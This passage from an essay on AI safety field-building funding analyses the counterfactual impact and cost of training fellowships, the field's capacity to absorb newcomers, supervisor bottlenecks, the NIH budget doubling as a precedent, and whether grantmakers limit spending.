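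Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and argues that people this motivated would probably have entered alignment research anyway. The alumni's answer supports this less than it seems to, because someone who would attend without a stipend must think the mentoring is worth several months of unpaid work, and may need it to get hired. The answer is better evidence that MATS could spend less on some stipends than that the programme has little effect.

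Displacement, where an alumnus takes a job that an equally good applicant would have filled, is harder to measure because programmes have to ask employers instead of participants. None of the 17 programmes has published anything about this. The nearest evidence Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, which counted 15 headhunting placements where the employer wasn't otherwise considering the person. Programmes could ask hiring managers what they would have done if the alumnus they recruited hadn't applied. The answers matter most for junior researchers, because there seem to be plenty of them.

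Placement rates can also miss some benefits. A competitive fellowship saves small employers some screening, even when the same person gets the job. Speed is another benefit, and Kidd says that MATS's main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to find people who would never have entered. Of the alumni surveyed in 2024, 10% said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. In the same survey, 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. Those two answers should have been separate, because "possibly" could mean a 10% chance.

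### Comparing people on either side of the line

One way to estimate a programme's effect is to compare the people who just got in with those who just missed out. Thomas-Walters recommends doing this with *regression discontinuity*, which works whenever an organisation scores applicants and admits those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally able and motivated, so a sudden jump in later success at the cutoff is probably due to the programme.

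To estimate the jump, a researcher fits an equation such as

Y = α + τD + β(s − c) + γD(s − c) + ε

where

- Y is 1 if the applicant is working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, and 0 otherwise
- D is 1 for people who were admitted and 0 for the rest
- s is the applicant's score and c is the cutoff
- β and γ allow success to rise with the score, at different rates on each side
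- α is the success rate of people just below the line, and ε is everything else that affects success

The result of interest is τ, the effect of admission on somebody right at the cutoff.

The method needs noisy scores near the cutoff, and AI safety programmes probably have those. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's reassessment of 60 junior researchers, whose ratings had changed by 1.37 points out of ten (one standard deviation) since the first impression. One of the two strongest performers had originally been rated "below average".

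It would also be cheap. The programmes already have the scores, and a researcher can find most people's jobs and publications online. Paying 200 past applicants $50 each to fill in a short form would cost $10,000, less than a single fellowship place could plausibly cost. Kidd's main objection to randomly assigning places at MATS, that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, doesn't apply here because the selection decisions have already been made. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

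Sample size is a more serious difficulty. If half the people who narrowly missed a place went on to work in safety, and 70% of those who narrowly got one did, a simple comparison would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A gap of ten percentage points would require nearly 390 in each. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and LASR 12 to 16, so they would have to pool their data with other programmes. MATS is large enough to begin such a study alone, and the people on its waiting lists are a natural comparison group because mentors have already ranked them.

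Some rejected applicants apply again, and others go to a different fellowship. About 26% of applicants to MATS in 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones would therefore measure the benefit of getting into MATS now rather than getting in later or going somewhere else. That is the right measure for a donor deciding whether MATS should have ten more places, but it would understate what the field would lose if every fellowship closed.

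Some organisers object that they run a programme mainly for its best three or so participants, who are well above the admissions cutoff. This is true, but those participants are also the most likely to succeed without help. And a funder with spare money is usually deciding whether to pay for extra places, which go to people near the cutoff.

No AI safety programme has published such a comparison. The closest example Thomas-Walters found in effective altruism was a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh, who compared changes among people who attended the movement's regional conferences with changes among people who hadn't, but didn't use the conferences' admission decisions. Kidd says Coefficient has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact, none of them public. After the audit, ML4Good published its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and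 said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### What the figures imply about cost

The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, has commissioned the most detailed models of what training is worth. Their unit is the *quality-adjusted research year*, which serves much the same purpose as the researcher-year in the cost formula above. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies the models to a fellowship in rationality with some AI safety content, an undergraduate course in machine-learning safety, a university group and research stipends for undergraduates. Companion models cover programmes for professionals. The results tentatively suggest that these programmes compare favourably with paying a talented research scientist for a year or a PhD student for five. They are meant to support decisions rather than settle them,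 which is sensible because they depend on how many participants would have entered the field anyway, and nobody has measured that.

The programmes' own figures narrow the range. At BlueDot, 20 of the 123 alumni working in safety (16%) may owe their entry to the course. At AI Safety Camp, eight of the 21 who began publishing (38%) may owe their start to the programme. For a fellowship, a counterfactual share between those two seems plausible. The share of fellows in safety work could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what MATS's non-respondents are doing. A full-time place might cost $40,000 to $80,000, though that is a guess. In the estimates below, as in the earlier example, half the entrants displace nobody, stay three years and are half as productive as a standard researcher.

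| Programme | Cost per place | Share of participants who enter only because of it | Training cost per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 course | About $550 | 1.5% to 6% | $13,000 to $50,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | $600 to $3,000 | 5% to 10% | $8,000 to $80,000 |
| Full-time fellowship | $40,000 to $80,000 | 6% to 34% | $156,000 to $1.85 million |

The lower BlueDot share assumes that only five of the 20 people needed the course. For a fellowship, the middle of the range is about $560,000, using a cost of $60,000, a 57% share in safety work and a counterfactual share of 25%. In the imaginary field described earlier, training was worth paying for only if it cost less than $600,000 per researcher-year, excluding supervision, so an average fellowship would barely meet that limit.

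The middle estimate falls substantially, to about $375,000, if fellowships get credit for helping the fellows who would have entered the field anyway to start six months sooner.

Courses and camps look like far better value than fellowships, but the comparison overstates their advantage. Few people can do useful research after 40 hours of reading and discussion, and many will also need a fellowship. If everyone BlueDot redirected then took a $60,000 fellowship place, each researcher-year would cost $80,000 more. The total would still be much lower than for the fellowship alone, because the expensive training would go to people who had entered the field only because of the course. However, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and MATS can each count the same person as a success, so a funder who adds up their claims will pay for some researchers two or three times.

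The largest uncertainty may be about founders. If one fellow in a hundred starts an organisation that wouldn't otherwise exist, and it employs ten standard researchers for three years who would otherwise have worked outside the field, that adds 0.3 researcher-years per fellowship place. This is nearly three times the total in the middle estimate, and would cut the training cost to about $150,000 per researcher-year. MATS's figure for alumni who have founded organisations (10%) could therefore matter more than its figure for those working in the field (80%). To judge this, a funder would need to know how large those organisations are, how good their work is and which would have existed anyway.

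## How many newcomers the field can absorb

Founders matter so much in that estimate because new organisations create jobs for other people. Existing organisations can take in only so many newcomers a year before their work gets worse, a limit called the field's *absorptive capacity*. Once the field reaches it, additional fellowships train people whom no organisation has room to hire.

### Firms, foreign aid and the next million dollars

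Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, used the term for a firm's ability to recognise useful knowledge from outside, take it in and make money from it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's staff already know. They cited an experiment in which students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language. They also warned that colleagues who share a specialised vocabulary understand each other easily, but may lose the ability to use expertise that reaches them in other words.

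Economists who study foreign aid were using the term "absorptive capacity" by the 1950s, and their meaning is more useful to a funder. *Absorptive Capacity and Achieving the MDGs* (Bourguignon and Sundberg, 2006), a paper on the United Nations' development targets for 2015, places the limit at the point where the return on extra aid falls below an acceptable minimum. For example, aid can pay for clinics faster than a country can train nurses, so each new clinic costs more to staff and treats its patients less well.

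The limit can be raised, though. *Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity* (Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2007) quotes the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who called limited capacity "the very reason that aid is needed". A donor who takes this view would, for example, pay to train nurses before building more clinics.

*Aid absorption* (Haider 2018), a review for the British government, found little systematic measurement of the size of the effect. One study in the review found that projects begun during a rapid increase in public investment were less likely to succeed, but the difference was fairly small. The aid literature therefore offers AI safety funders some likely mechanisms, but no estimate they can apply to their own field.

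### Four things a newcomer needs

A newcomer to AI safety needs a paid post, a supervisor, and managers and operations staff who keep the organisation running. Somebody also has to find and assess the newcomer in the first place. The formula in the earlier section on shortages assumed that more researchers always add a little output. If these four things can't replace each other, the scarcest one sets the limit. Here is an imaginary field:

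| What newcomers need | Newcomers it allows per year |
|---|---|
| Paid posts | 300 |
| Managers and operations staff | 200 |
| Supervisors | 150 |
| Hiring effort | 100 |

The field in this example takes in 100 people a year. More money for posts would not raise that number. Doubling the effort that goes into hiring would raise it to 150, at which point the field would run out of supervisors. Real organisations are more flexible, since a researcher can do some of the accounts, but the example shows how a field can have money and applicants and still not grow.

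### Why employers avoid beginners

John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS Research in late 2025. Interviewees at technical organisations said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, even if there is money to employ more. This helps explain why employers avoid beginners and look for people who can set their own direction and contribute immediately. Hiring this way makes sense for each employer but hurts the field, because juniors need those jobs to become senior.

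Hiring mistakes also do more harm when supervision is scarce, because a struggling recruit takes up time that a better one could have used. The employers therefore trusted their own experience of working with someone most, followed by a strong endorsement from a respected colleague whose standards they knew. They gave both more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

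AI coding tools have made things harder for beginners. According to the interviewees, senior engineers notice and correct badly designed generated code, while juniors often accept it and build software that somebody has to rewrite. A junior with an AI tool can therefore produce a lot more work for a supervisor to check. Coding agents have improved greatly since late 2025, so this complaint may already be less true, but someone still has to decide what is worth building and whether an experiment answers the question.

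Two of the findings concern organisations where supervision wasn't the main obstacle to taking on newcomers, and where another fellowship cohort would do little to help. Some large organisations had senior staff with time to spare but couldn't recruit because of internal limits on headcount. When the leading AI companies need people to build safety methods into their products, they mostly choose from their own engineers, because the work requires years of software experience and knowledge of the company's systems.

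MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions. It interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work, and it hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up. MATS has an obvious interest in arguing that fellowships are important for hiring, but its finding that there are too few places for juniors is more believable because it is awkward for an organisation that trains them.

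### Hundreds of applicants for an empty post

Another set of interviews, from 2026, covers people who shouldn't need much supervision. The interviewers spoke to 18 professionals who were trying to move into AI safety after an average of 15 years in areas such as technology, law, government and consulting. They also spoke to seven leaders and recruitment specialists in the field. Most of the professionals got in touch after the interviewers' first article on the subject, so people with complaints are probably over-represented.

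One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Yet employers left posts open for months, and some said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who wasn't familiar with the earlier work.

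One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready for the next stage. But other recruiters met applicants who couldn't talk about the experience listed on their own CVs, and AI-written applications have made this more common. CVs were also a poor guide to ability. At one organisation, people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

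Three organisations admitted they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field, and nine of the professionals didn't know what employers wanted to see. Some employers screened for attendance at the community's events or fluency in its vocabulary, which is close to the danger Cohen and Levinthal described. One applicant with ten years' experience in product development heard that building something would show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Several people told a public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees were too rule-bound for AI safety.

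An employer can have plenty of applicants, some of them good, and still leave posts empty because finding the good ones takes so much staff time. Suppose 670 people apply and 20 are suitable. Reading each CV for five minutes takes 56 hours. If this first sift passes 80% of the suitable people and 10% of the others, 16 suitable candidates and 65 unsuitable ones remain. The employer then has to test all 81, and the staff who can judge those tests are often already short of time.

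A trusted reference screens candidates much more efficiently. If it also passes 80% of the suitable people but only 1% of the others, the employer is left with 16 suitable candidates and six or seven unsuitable ones. But only people who have already worked with someone in the field can get such a reference. So the employer recruits through personal connections or keeps looking, and suitable outsiders don't get hired.

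Junior researchers need years of supervision that few people can give, while experienced outsiders mainly need an employer who can recognise their skills, and perhaps a few weeks to learn about the field. An earlier round of eight interviews with employers included one organisation that had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who picked up enough background within weeks and made a large difference. The employers disagreed about whether this would work for research managers, who may need to understand the research itself.

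Part of the problem is bad hiring. Recruitment specialists had to screen people for "taste" or "judgement" without an agreed definition of either, and some job descriptions combined several professions into one post. Fixing this would cost little and wouldn't require training more applicants. The delay does harm, since seven of the professionals had reached the point where continuing no longer seemed sustainable.

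### A model of supervisors and juniors

The effect of supervision on growth is easier to see in a small model. Suppose that

- S is the number of supervisors
- k is the number of juniors each one can supervise
- L is how many years a junior needs supervision
- p is the share of juniors who then become supervisors
- d is the share of supervisors who leave each year

The number of juniors who finish each year, and so leave a place for someone new, is

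kS/L

and the yearly growth rate of the number of supervisors is

pk/L − d

A hypothetical field has 150 supervisors, each with three juniors who stay for three years. Of the 450 juniors, 150 finish each year, which creates 150 openings. If 30% of those who finish become supervisors and 10% of existing supervisors leave each year, the field gains 45 supervisors and loses 15, so the total rises by 30, or 20%. If each additional supervisor takes on three juniors, that adds 90 openings, for a total of 240.

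Zurek expected 2,000 or more people to finish fellowships in 2026. This imaginary field would need at least 1,250 supervisors to give each of them a junior post. Many fellows don't need one, because they start a doctorate, take another fellowship or join a government. But even if only a quarter needed a junior post, at least 500 people would compete for 240 openings.

Different grants have very different effects in the model:

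| Change | Junior places straight away | Yearly growth in supervisors | Supervisors after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 20% | 373 |
| Train 300 more juniors a year | 450 | 20% | 373 |
| Hire 20 supervisors from outside the field, once | 510 | 20% | 423 |
| Halve the share of supervisors who leave | 450 | 25% | 458 |
| Help each supervisor take four juniors | 600 | 30% | 557 |
| Raise the share of juniors who become supervisors to 40% | 450 | 30% | 557 |

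Training 300 more juniors at $60,000 each would cost $18 million a year and add no researchers, because every place is already full. Hiring 20 supervisors at $400,000 each, and 60 juniors for them to supervise at $200,000 each, would cost $20 million a year and add 80 researchers. After five years, the field would also have 50 more supervisors than it otherwise would.

This somewhat understates the benefit of training, because employers with more applicants to choose from might pick better ones. If that raised the share of hires who become supervisors from 30% to 33%, the number of supervisors would grow by 23% a year instead of 20%. But a larger pool only helps if employers can tell which applicants are good, and they already struggle with hundreds of applications per post.

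Organisations could also give each supervisor five juniors instead of three. Each junior would get less attention, so a smaller share of them would become supervisors. As long as that share stayed above 18%, the field would still gain supervisors faster than before. If it fell to 10%, growth would slow to about 7% a year. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly mentoring gets worse as teams grow, although fellowships with a hundred mentors could measure it fairly easily.

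The 30% is a guess, and in universities the equivalent figure is often lower. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) reports that the number of computer science doctorates awarded in North America grew by 7% a year between 2003 and 2014, while the number of faculty in 104 departments grew by 1.4% a year. At those rates, annual doctorates doubled over that period and faculty increased by a sixth. *A Discrete-Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (2026) identifies faculty posts as the tightest stage in American mathematics, because there are few of them and people hold them for a long time.

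A well-funded AI safety organisation can promote someone without waiting for a professor to retire. So the field could do better than universities, provided that its juniors learn to lead research. If only 10% of them did, the number of supervisors in the model would never grow.

### When the United States doubled its medical research budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is a well-documented case of funding growing faster than the number of senior posts. Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised the NIH's yearly budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines how this affected scientists' careers.

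The number of postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate) rose quickly, while the number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. Much of the increase came from scientists born abroad. But other figures in the same paper show a smaller gap, with biology postdocs growing by 18% and senior life-science faculty by 13%. There were already 54 postdocs for every 100 tenured life scientists in 1987, and 77 by 1999, when the doubling had only just begun, so the extra money seems to have continued this trend rather than started it.

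The real trouble came when growth stopped. After 2003 the budget rose more slowly than costs, and by 2007 it had lost 10.9% of its purchasing power. These are the results for the NIH's main grant to individual scientists:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
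| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

The NIH made fewer of these awards in 2006 than before the doubling, partly because the awards had grown. Scientists responded to the worse odds by applying more often, and by 2007 the successful ones were submitting about two proposals per award. *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (Gomez Diaz, 2012) found that researchers were spending significantly more time writing proposals than before the doubling.

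Young scientists suffered most. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s got academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20–30% of the larger group of postdocs in the 2000s could expect an academic research position. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they explain that people who trained during the boom had to compete for jobs after it, when there might be fewer independent posts than when they started.

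It is less clear whether the money produced much science. The number of American biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the doubling, or whether the papers got better.

Growth in funding can leave trainees without jobs when it levels off, even if no funder cuts its budget. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers grows by 200 a year until it reaches 2,000, and 10% of its researchers leave each year. In the last year of growth it needs 380 recruits, 200 to grow and 180 to replace people who leave. The next year it needs only 200 replacements. If training programmes still produce 380 people, 180 of them won't find jobs in the field.

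Freeman and Van Reenen recommend growing gradually, because expanding quickly causes disproportionate disruption. If disruption rises with the square of the number of recruits, taking 100 people in one year causes five times as much disruption as taking 20 a year for five years. They also suggest that each grant include some money for a reserve, which could support researchers when funding levels off. AI safety funders may have good reasons to expand faster, but a reserve would still be useful.

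AI safety differs from NIH-funded research in several ways that weaken the comparison. NIH-funded laboratories readily hired postdocs, who did most of the hands-on work, so researchers queued for permanent posts after years in temporary jobs. AI safety organisations turn juniors away at the start, so those juniors lose months rather than a decade. A machine-learning engineer who fails to get in can usually earn a good living elsewhere. AI safety nonprofits can also create senior posts much more freely than universities can.

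AI safety may be more exposed in one respect, because a fall in a few AI companies' share prices could end its funding boom faster than Congress ended the NIH's.

### Grants that make room for more people

Research managers are a promising use of money because they can take over work that doesn't need a senior researcher, such as planning projects, checking progress and helping with writing, leaving supervisors to judge the research. If one manager for every five supervisors let each supervisor take a fourth junior, 30 managers would create 150 places. If each manager cost $200,000 a year, each place would cost $40,000 a year, not counting the junior's pay. The ratio is invented, but a fellowship could test it by giving managers to a random half of its mentors.

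Hiring senior researchers creates more places for newcomers only if they come from outside the field. If a grant lets one nonprofit hire another's research lead, three junior places probably move with the lead. Foreign aid has a similar problem, as Haider points out, when donors hire away the civil servants who were supposed to manage the aid. Experienced machine-learning researchers from companies and universities are better to recruit, although they may need time to learn which safety problems matter.

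Freeman and Van Reenen argue that, between equally competent researchers, funders should prefer the younger one, who has more years left to use what a project teaches. In AI safety, a grant for a capable junior to lead a project could help them become a supervisor sooner. If juniors in the model took two years instead of three to become supervisors, and as many of them did so, growth would rise from 20% to 35% a year.

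If an organisation can't hire three researchers until it finds a head of operations, it loses two researcher-years of work during an eight-month search. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley run by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation. Some residents are working as chiefs of staff at new or growing organisations, and others are building a talent directory for employers to share. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton are running three-day workshops for experienced professionals who are considering a move into the field.

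Stipends for the 27 residents, at $6,000 a month each, come to about $490,000, before housing and travel. The programme is too new to have shown results, but it is an example of a training grant that could increase the field's capacity to absorb newcomers instead of using it up.

Founders also create jobs, but each new organisation needs supervisors and somebody to run it. When a founder leaves a senior job, the old employer loses some capacity, so the field gains less than the new organisation's headcount. Funders get more from founders who weren't supervising anyone before. Five of the 18 career-changers had begun building something of their own after months of trying to enter the field. One interviewee worried that this would produce many disconnected projects when promising existing ones needed help to grow. That seems a fair reason to check whether a would-be founder could do more by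 joining an existing project.

Better references may be the cheapest improvement. Employers told MATS Research they would like each fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Mentors will be tempted to exaggerate because they like their fellows and want them to get jobs. A funder could pay someone to compare each mentor's past ratings with how the fellows turned out, so employers would know which mentors' ratings to trust.

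People who never attend a fellowship can't get references from one. For them, one of the career-changers suggested copying the former US Presidential Management Fellowship, which gave graduates from any field a single national assessment. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and then had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has many small employers with different needs, so a shared assessment would save time only if those employers let people who passed it skip their early hiring rounds.

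## Grant quality and the shortage of people to judge grants

Funders, like employers, get hundreds of applicants and have few staff who can tell which ones are good. A funder with money to spare can approve more of the applications it already gets or find more people to judge them. Approving more is quicker, but the added grants will usually be worse than its existing ones.

### Why the next grant is worse than the average

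A *funding bar* is the lowest expected value at which a funder will still make a grant. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a fundraising letter that quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient on the bar its global health teams use. Each dollar has to produce $1,000 of benefit, in Coefficient's own units. At that rate, Coefficient would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance that Congress repeals the Jones Act ten years early. The Act restricts shipping between American ports, and these figures imply that repealing it early would be worth about $170 billion. A funder can therefore have a demanding bar and still make grants that each have a 99% chance of failing.

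A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a bar is high, either. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog Astral Codex Ten made 42 grants from 654 applications to its grants programme, or about 6%. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37% in 2022–23, according to Bergal and colleagues. Differences in who applied might explain the entire gap.

In an imaginary example, 100 people each apply for $50,000 to train for AI safety work, and 20 of them would succeed. A strict review funds 70% of those 20 and 20% of the other 80. If the funder lowers its bar, it funds 90% of the 20 and 50% of the 80.

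| | Strict review | Looser review | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants that succeed | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| Grants that fail | 16 | 40 | 24 |
| Success rate | 47% | 31% | 14% |
| Cost per success | $107,000 | $161,000 | $350,000 |

If a success is worth $200,000, the 28 added grants produce only $800,000 of value at a cost of $1.4 million. A funder that looks only at its average would miss this loss, because the looser round as a whole still looks like good value at $161,000 per success.

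Funding the added grants can still be right. Each added success comes with seven grants, six of which fail, so the funder should go ahead if

V > 7rc + 6H

where

- V is the value of a success
- c is the cost of a grant
- r is the value that a dollar would produce in its best other use
- H is the harm done by a failure

If failures do no harm and a dollar would produce $1 of value elsewhere (r = 1), a success has to be worth more than $350,000. That threshold rises to $470,000 if each failure does $20,000 of harm, and to $820,000 if, with the same harm, a dollar would produce $2 of value elsewhere.

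Whether training grants meet that threshold depends on what counts as a success. In the imaginary fellowship discussed earlier, most people who got safety jobs would have got them anyway or displaced somebody similar. With that example's figures and a researcher-year valued at $1 million, each person who got a job was worth about $135,000 after salaries. That would justify the strict review but not the looser one. Someone who enters the field only because of the grant and displaces nobody would be worth about $900,000, which would easily justify the added grants. So a funder can set a generous bar for people who need the money to enter the field, and should set a stricter one for people who are already on their way into it.

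Better reviewing could produce the same four extra successes for much less money. If reviewers could find 90% of the good applicants while still approving only 20% of the rest, the funder would make four additional grants instead of 28, saving $1.2 million per hundred applicants. It could spend most of that on reviewing and still save money. Nobody knows how much extra reviewing improves decisions about training grants, but this is the basic argument for hiring more grantmakers.

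Coefficient's technical safety team offers some evidence that a funder can grow without making worse grants. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel reports that the team roughly tripled both its staff and its grants within a year, and that it thinks the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. But the team is judging its own grants, and most are too recent to have shown results. It also had only three grant investigators after tripling, so the first few recruits may have found excellent opportunities that the tenth won't.

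### What weak grants can damage

The simplest harm is bad research. If 200 people each spend an hour on a worthless paper, the field loses five weeks of full-time work. But most weak papers probably go unread, and nobody seems to have measured the loss.

A popular but mistaken line of research could waste far more time. In a discussion started by *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood argued that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, was "probably pretty bad" for AI safety overall because of what the people working on it could have done instead. Many researchers would disagree. If Shlegeris is right, the damage came from a fashionable subject attracting able people, which stricter review of individual applicants wouldn't have prevented.

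Something similar applies to grants that end up speeding AI development. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* described Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI, an unusually capable organisation, as "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". The only figure for trainees comes from MATS's 2024 alumni survey, in which one person was working on making AI more capable. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because people doing that work had little reason to reply. A trainee who struggles to do safety research is also unlikely to speed up a frontier company much, so funders should worry more about what their best trainees do next than about what their worst do.

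Spare money can also attract people who mainly want the money. Suppose 100 applicants with no chance of success join the original 100. The strict reviewers still approve a fifth of the unsuitable applicants, so they make 36 bad grants instead of 16. The share of grants that succeed falls from 47% to 28%, and the funder loses another $1 million, although the reviewers are as good as before.

AI-written applications probably make this worse. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, by someone who funds research on AI systems that accept correction, treats signs of AI-written prose as a warning. The funder thinks only applications that might be either very promising or an attempt at deception are worth much time. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform, scores each application with Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. These filters will catch some lazy applicants, but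 they may also penalise honest ones who use AI because their English is poor.

A bad grant can embarrass the funder and its other grantees. But the worst scandal to hit these funders, the collapse of FTX, involved a donor rather than a grantee. Fear of embarrassment also does harm. Lightcone Commons complains that many funders police the reputations of the people they fund because they care more about good publicity than impact. It competes with these funders for donors, so it has a reason to exaggerate.

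That complaint is one example of a bias towards projects that are safe and easy to judge. Braun thinks that both jobs and funding discourage ambitious research. Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, expects new donors to give mainly to safe, easily judged choices or to cautious organisations that all make the same mistakes, and to miss small and unusual projects. Astral Codex Ten says it turned down some great ideas because it couldn't evaluate them deeply enough. A colleague of Mendel's says that without Mendel, Coefficient would have made fewer grants for interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew less about those subjects and was less comfortable defending such grants.

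#### The case for taking more risks

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small funder, argues in *Our grantmaking process* that grantmakers should act more like venture capitalists, who expect a few large successes to make up for many failures. For example, most niche policy proposals fail, but one might influence a national government. Risky grants can also teach other funders. The fund's team was the first to pay for Robert Miles's explanatory videos about AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of public communication.

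Suppose two projects each cost $50,000. One has an 80% chance of producing $100,000 of value, and the other has a 5% chance of producing $5 million. The first is worth $80,000 on average and the second $250,000, but a grantmaker who wants a good success rate will choose the first.

This is an argument for funding strange applications rather than mediocre ones. The corrigibility grantmaker also thinks that most of the value comes from a few outliers, and concludes that marginal applicants should usually get nothing. These views are compatible, because an applicant who divides the reviewers may be a good bet, while one they all consider passable probably isn't.

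Caution also hurts applicants. When the Long-Term Future Fund put some promising grants on hold in 2023, one person who had applied in late April reported hearing nothing back. Someone deciding whether to leave a job can't wait indefinitely. For small training grants, there is little evidence that a failed grant does serious harm, so too much caution probably does more damage than too little. A funder still has to weigh the cost of failed grants against other uses of the money.

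### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

Muehlhauser argued in May 2026 that the main obstacle to spending more on AI safety was a lack of people to choose the grants. A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, which could pay for dozens or hundreds of people. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient often finishes a hiring round with fewer recruits than it wanted. In 2024, Mendel was the last candidate left for the technical job.

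Hazell estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, which suggests a severe shortage. Coefficient's planned budget for 2026 alone comes to roughly $17 million to $33 million for each of them. The estimate was quick and low-confidence, and it leaves out managers and advisers who help with grants.

But money held for a year can still be spent later. If a dollar spent next year does 80% as much good as a dollar spent now, moving $30 million a year earlier adds the equivalent of $6 million, not $30 million. That is still 30 times a salary of $200,000. The benefit is larger if AI is advancing so fast that some grants will soon be too late, or if the shortage delays the money for several years.

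#### Organisations that could already use the money

One reader, a former temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the shortage could be so serious. The reader named five existing organisations (Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell) that could each use another $10 million. The reader argued that if temporary grantmakers could find such opportunities in a month or two, Coefficient should be able to as well, and that if the job was much harder than that, the Fund should stop doing it.

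Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular organisations but gave four reasons why a good one might still lack money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to clear Coefficient's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion.

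Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. More staff at Coefficient wouldn't fix the first, and the second is a decision about where to set the bar. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Even if all five took the extra money, they would use $50 million, about 5% of Coefficient's AI budget for the year. So the reader was probably right that some money could go out quickly, but not enough to use up the surplus.

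Muehlhauser also said that Coefficient sometimes knew things about a grantee that made it less enthusiastic than the temporary grantmakers were. Another reader suggested that Coefficient share more of what it knows with other funders.

#### Twenty-eight people for every grantmaker

A second reader divided 1,400 people in the field by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. The reader thought one grantmaker could probably handle more than that, since many of those people need no grants and many grants are renewals.

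A Coefficient grantmaker replied that this was the wrong ratio, because what matters is how many people could work in AI safety if somebody funded them. Finding those people takes much longer than renewing a grant, and even renewals can involve advice on strategy and help with hiring. The reader wasn't convinced, since almost anyone in the world might count under that definition.

Grantmakers look scarce relative to the money but plentiful relative to the people already in the field, which helps to explain the disagreement. Coefficient's budget works out at $20 million for each of 50 grantmakers, while 28 people at $200,000 each cost only $5.6 million. Hiring more grantmakers to judge the same people would achieve little. Additional grantmakers will be valuable if they can find new people and start new projects, or if the existing people can each make good use of far more money.

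For another commenter, the central question was whether active grantmaking works, because if it doesn't, extra grantmakers have little to do when money is plentiful and strong applicants are few. The commenter had not seen good enough evidence to be confident that it works, and wondered whether funders should put more into ordinary field-building instead. Training grants and grantmakers' salaries therefore compete for the same surplus. Training looks like the better use of it unless capable people already exist and nobody has asked them, in which case hiring grantmakers looks better.

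#### Lowering the standard of scrutiny

Several readers asked why Coefficient didn't investigate each grant less thoroughly or hire slightly weaker grantmakers. A commenter with some knowledge of the field thought funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year before. Active grantmaking is harder to speed up, because a grantmaker who misjudges a founder may spend months helping the wrong person.

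Muehlhauser replied that managers' time was scarce too, so Coefficient wouldn't hire people below its bar. It can hire recent graduates, but only as many as its experienced staff can manage. Mendel expected the technical team's bar to be slightly lower than before, but thought lowering it a lot would do diffuse long-term damage. Mendel also acknowledged that Coefficient might be making the wrong trade-off.

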